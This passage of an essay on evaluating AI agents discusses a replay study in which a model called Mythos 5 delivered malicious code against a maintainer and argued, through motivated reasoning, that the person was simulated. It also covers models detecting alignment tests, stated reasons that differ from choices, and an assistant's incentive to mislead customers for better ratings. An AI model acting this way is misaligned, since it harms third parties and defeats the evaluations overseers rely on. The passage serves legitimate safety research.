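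The result doesn't show that the model wanted to hurt anyone. Showing that would require evidence that it attacked more often because a real person would suffer. The result also doesn't show that the model was pursuing the exercise's goal. The summary contained a nearly complete plan, and a model that tends to finish any plan in its context would have behaved the same way.

The researchers could separate these two explanations by leaving the maintainer as described and changing whether the attack helps. For example, the record might show that the project's code never reaches the target network. If the model then gave up the attack and looked for another way in, that would be good evidence that it had attacked to achieve its goal. If it carried on, a habit would be more likely. A wider evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios provides some indirect evidence for the first explanation. When Mythos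 5 did not go through with an attack, its written reasoning mainly mentioned practical barriers, not harm or scope. However, these are stated reasons, and the same study found that the model's statements don't always match its choices.

Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engaged in "motivated reasoning", favouring whatever conclusion let it complete its task. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, and all of them supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. In one example, a model took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files.

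The errors all favor continuing the task, which is suspicious, but a strong expectation that exercises contain only simulated people would produce the same pattern. Testers could distinguish the two explanations by changing the replay so that the task can continue only if the person is real, then checking whether the system now makes invalid arguments that the person is real.

Comparing models is also harder because they may recognise a test. In the wider evaluation, Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%. But newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't be confident that better alignment explains the fall. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and still attempted delivery in 32%.

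### What adaptation implies about the inside

An operator can't test a system's behaviour under every possible change, so it would help if a few tests supported conclusions about what the system has learned. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that any system that performs well under a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment.

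The theorem concerns a system that makes one decision to earn a known utility. Its environment is a set of causally linked variables. The experimenter may fix a variable, remap its values, or do either with some probability, and tells the system what has changed. Regret is the system's shortfall from the best policy. If regret is zero for every such change, then in almost all cases the experimenter can use the system's choices alone to recover the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that influence the utility. If regret is at most δ, the experimenter can recover an approximation, and for small δ its errors grow in proportion to δ.

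The proof looks for the points at which the best choice flips. The mouse shows the idea if we take away the ice, so that it always ends up where it chose to go. Without interference, the cheese is on the right with probability q. The experimenter now moves the cheese to the left with probability m, and tells the mouse m. The cheese is on the right with probability (1 − m)q, and a mouse that chooses well will switch from right to left when

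(1 − m)q = ½.

If the mouse switches at m = 4/9, then q = ½ ÷ 5/9 = 0.9. The experimenter has inferred how often the mouse expects the cheese to be on the right from its behavior alone. With more variables, the experimenter needs many such switching points, including some found by mixing changes to several variables at once.

This gives inspectors a good reason to look for causal knowledge in the activations of a system that adapts widely. If they find none, they should first suspect that their tools missed it. The theorem also covers systems that have to detect changes themselves, because handling an unannounced change requires all the knowledge needed to handle an announced one.

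But the paper supports a narrower conclusion than its title suggests. The system's policy is "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, which means that one could work out the causal model from the policy, but the network need not contain a readable version of it. A printed table listing the right choice for every possible change would also meet the condition. In a language model, some of the knowledge may also come from the record in the context, so an inspector should examine the activations while that record is present.

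A causal model doesn't show which goal a system has either. Richens and Everitt prove, as the converse of their main result, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies for any utility defined on the same variables. The assistant that pursues punctuality and the one that pursues the stated goal could therefore have identical knowledge of parcels. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose reading properties such as the persistence of goals directly from activations, but haven't yet tested the idea.

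Two of the theorem's conditions also limit its use here. First, it requires good performance under changes to every variable in the environment. The parcel test makes only a single swap, which a program that counts deliveries could handle. Second, the theorem applies only where the decision doesn't affect the utility by changing the environment, as when a doctor classifies a patient's risk. The parcel assistant's choice affects when the parcel arrives, so the proof doesn't cover it, though Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases.

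### How far past behaviour predicts new behaviour

Companies usually have long logs of a system under ordinary conditions and very few under the conditions they fear. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what observers can infer from such logs, even for an ideally competent system. They assume the system knows the true effects of its decisions in the observed environment and always picks the best decision according to its own world model. They call the system weakly predictable after conditions change if observers can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if they can rule out all but one.

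One example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure also affects recovery. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients taking a second drug that holds blood pressure at a certain level. In the existing data, 40% of patients naturally have blood pressure at that level. Among them, treatment 0 works for half and treatment 1 works for everyone, so treatment 1 looks better.

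But nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond with their blood pressure at that level. If all patients take the second drug, the share who recover could be anywhere

between 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 with treatment 0,

between 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 and 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 with treatment 1.

The AI's world model might rate treatment 1's success rate as much as 0.8 higher than treatment 0's, or as much as 0.4 lower. Models at both extremes fit every observation, so the observers can't rule out the AI choosing either treatment. They could rule out treatment 0 if the new condition had been more common in the data. If 90% of patients had naturally been at that level, with the same success rates among them, treatment 0's overall success rate would be between 0.45 and 0.55 and treatment 1's between 0.9 and 1.0, so a competent AI would never choose treatment 0.

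Bellot and colleagues prove that observing the system in more environments narrows these ranges. Uncertainty about the system's goal widens them. For example, suppose the AI has learned its own notion of health, which agrees with the intended measure at least 90% of the time when that measure indicates health. Under its model, treatment 1 could then be worse by as much as 0.64, instead of 0.4. If the AI learns that some rule has changed, but neither it nor the observers know how, the observers cannot rule out any decision, however much past behaviour they have seen.

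These limits are consistent with the theorem about causal models, because that theorem starts from a system's choices under a huge range of changes, while the limits apply to observers who have seen only one or a few environments. Both results are reasons to test the feared change directly. We can't determine what the assistant will do after a swap from records of ordinary parcels, but we can estimate it fairly precisely from 200 sessions with the tools swapped. Those sessions still provide little evidence about what it would do with a third tool, or if a manager tried to switch it off.

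### Incentive analysis

Incentive analysis is an alternative to testing a system. It uses a causal graph of the system to identify which variables the system would gain by influencing. In the simplest version, a system has a reason to control a variable only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from the system's decision to its utility. Kenton and colleagues showed with the actor and critic that the analysis fails if the graph is wrong.

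A graph of how a frozen model was trained may be wrong for the deployed system. Suppose the developers trained the parcel assistant only on whether deliveries arrived. Their graph contains no customer ratings, so under that graph the assistant has no reason to influence them. The company then adds a memory that stores each customer's rating and asks the assistant to keep ratings high. If tests show that the assistant's messages respond to how customers rate, and stop responding when the ratings no longer depend on the messages, the graph of the deployed system should include the rating as a utility. The customer's mood lies on the path from message to rating, so the assistant has a reason to influence that mood, for instance by giving overly optimistic delivery estimates if customers rate before the parcel arrives.

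The weights are the same in both graphs, so a safety analysis of the model alone doesn't carry over to every product built on it. Adding a memory or a feedback score is a reason to redo the analysis. The company can also try to remove the arrow by keeping ratings out of the context. It should then repeat the test, because angry or grateful messages from customers may carry much the same information.

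The graph should record which rules affect the system's choices, not which ones it mentions when asked. An analyst relying on Mythos 5's answers to direct questions would have drawn an arrow from harm to the decision to attack, but its choices in the replays showed no sign of that dependence. An analyst should also treat announced and unannounced changes separately, because otherwise the graph may include an arrow that holds only in some cases.

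### Whether anyone can run these experiments

When *Discovering Agents* appeared, some readers doubted that its procedure could identify agents in the real world. One objected that the procedure needs variables already divided into single events and standing rules, and physical systems don't come divided that way. Another argued that if nobody can intervene on a rule, or observe it separately from the events it governs, the rule exists only in the modeller's imagination.

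A coauthor replied that causal graphs of agents are mainly valuable for clarifying concepts, and at first called practical algorithms almost irrelevant. After a critic pointed out that the paper repeatedly refers to empirical data and real systems, the coauthor conceded having put the point slightly too strongly, but maintained that no algorithm can yet list all the agents in an environment. On this view, claims about agency and incentives have a definite meaning as long as someone could run the experiment in principle, even if nobody does.

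The reply is convincing as a defense of the definition, because we can explain why the rewired thermostat and the firm differ without rebuilding a market. But the objection has some force for a company that is about to release an assistant and needs a test result. Ten object-level variables and their ten mechanisms make 380 ordered pairs. The full procedure tests every pair while holding everything else fixed, usually at several settings. The author suggested merging variables to reduce the number of pairs, and expected the merged model to still show whether there is an agent, but not how many there are.

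A test for one suspected outcome takes far less work. The parcel test needs only 1,000 choices from the model, because the software makes all the practice choices, and copies of a frozen model can work in parallel. Järviniemi and colleagues ran 225 replays of up to 50 turns each for each of ten models. It is still difficult to suspect the right outcome in advance and to change the rule realistically. A company can quickly swap two tools in its own software, but it has to simulate customers because it can't change how real ones react to a misleading message. The models most worth testing may also be the most likely to notice that the customers are simulated.
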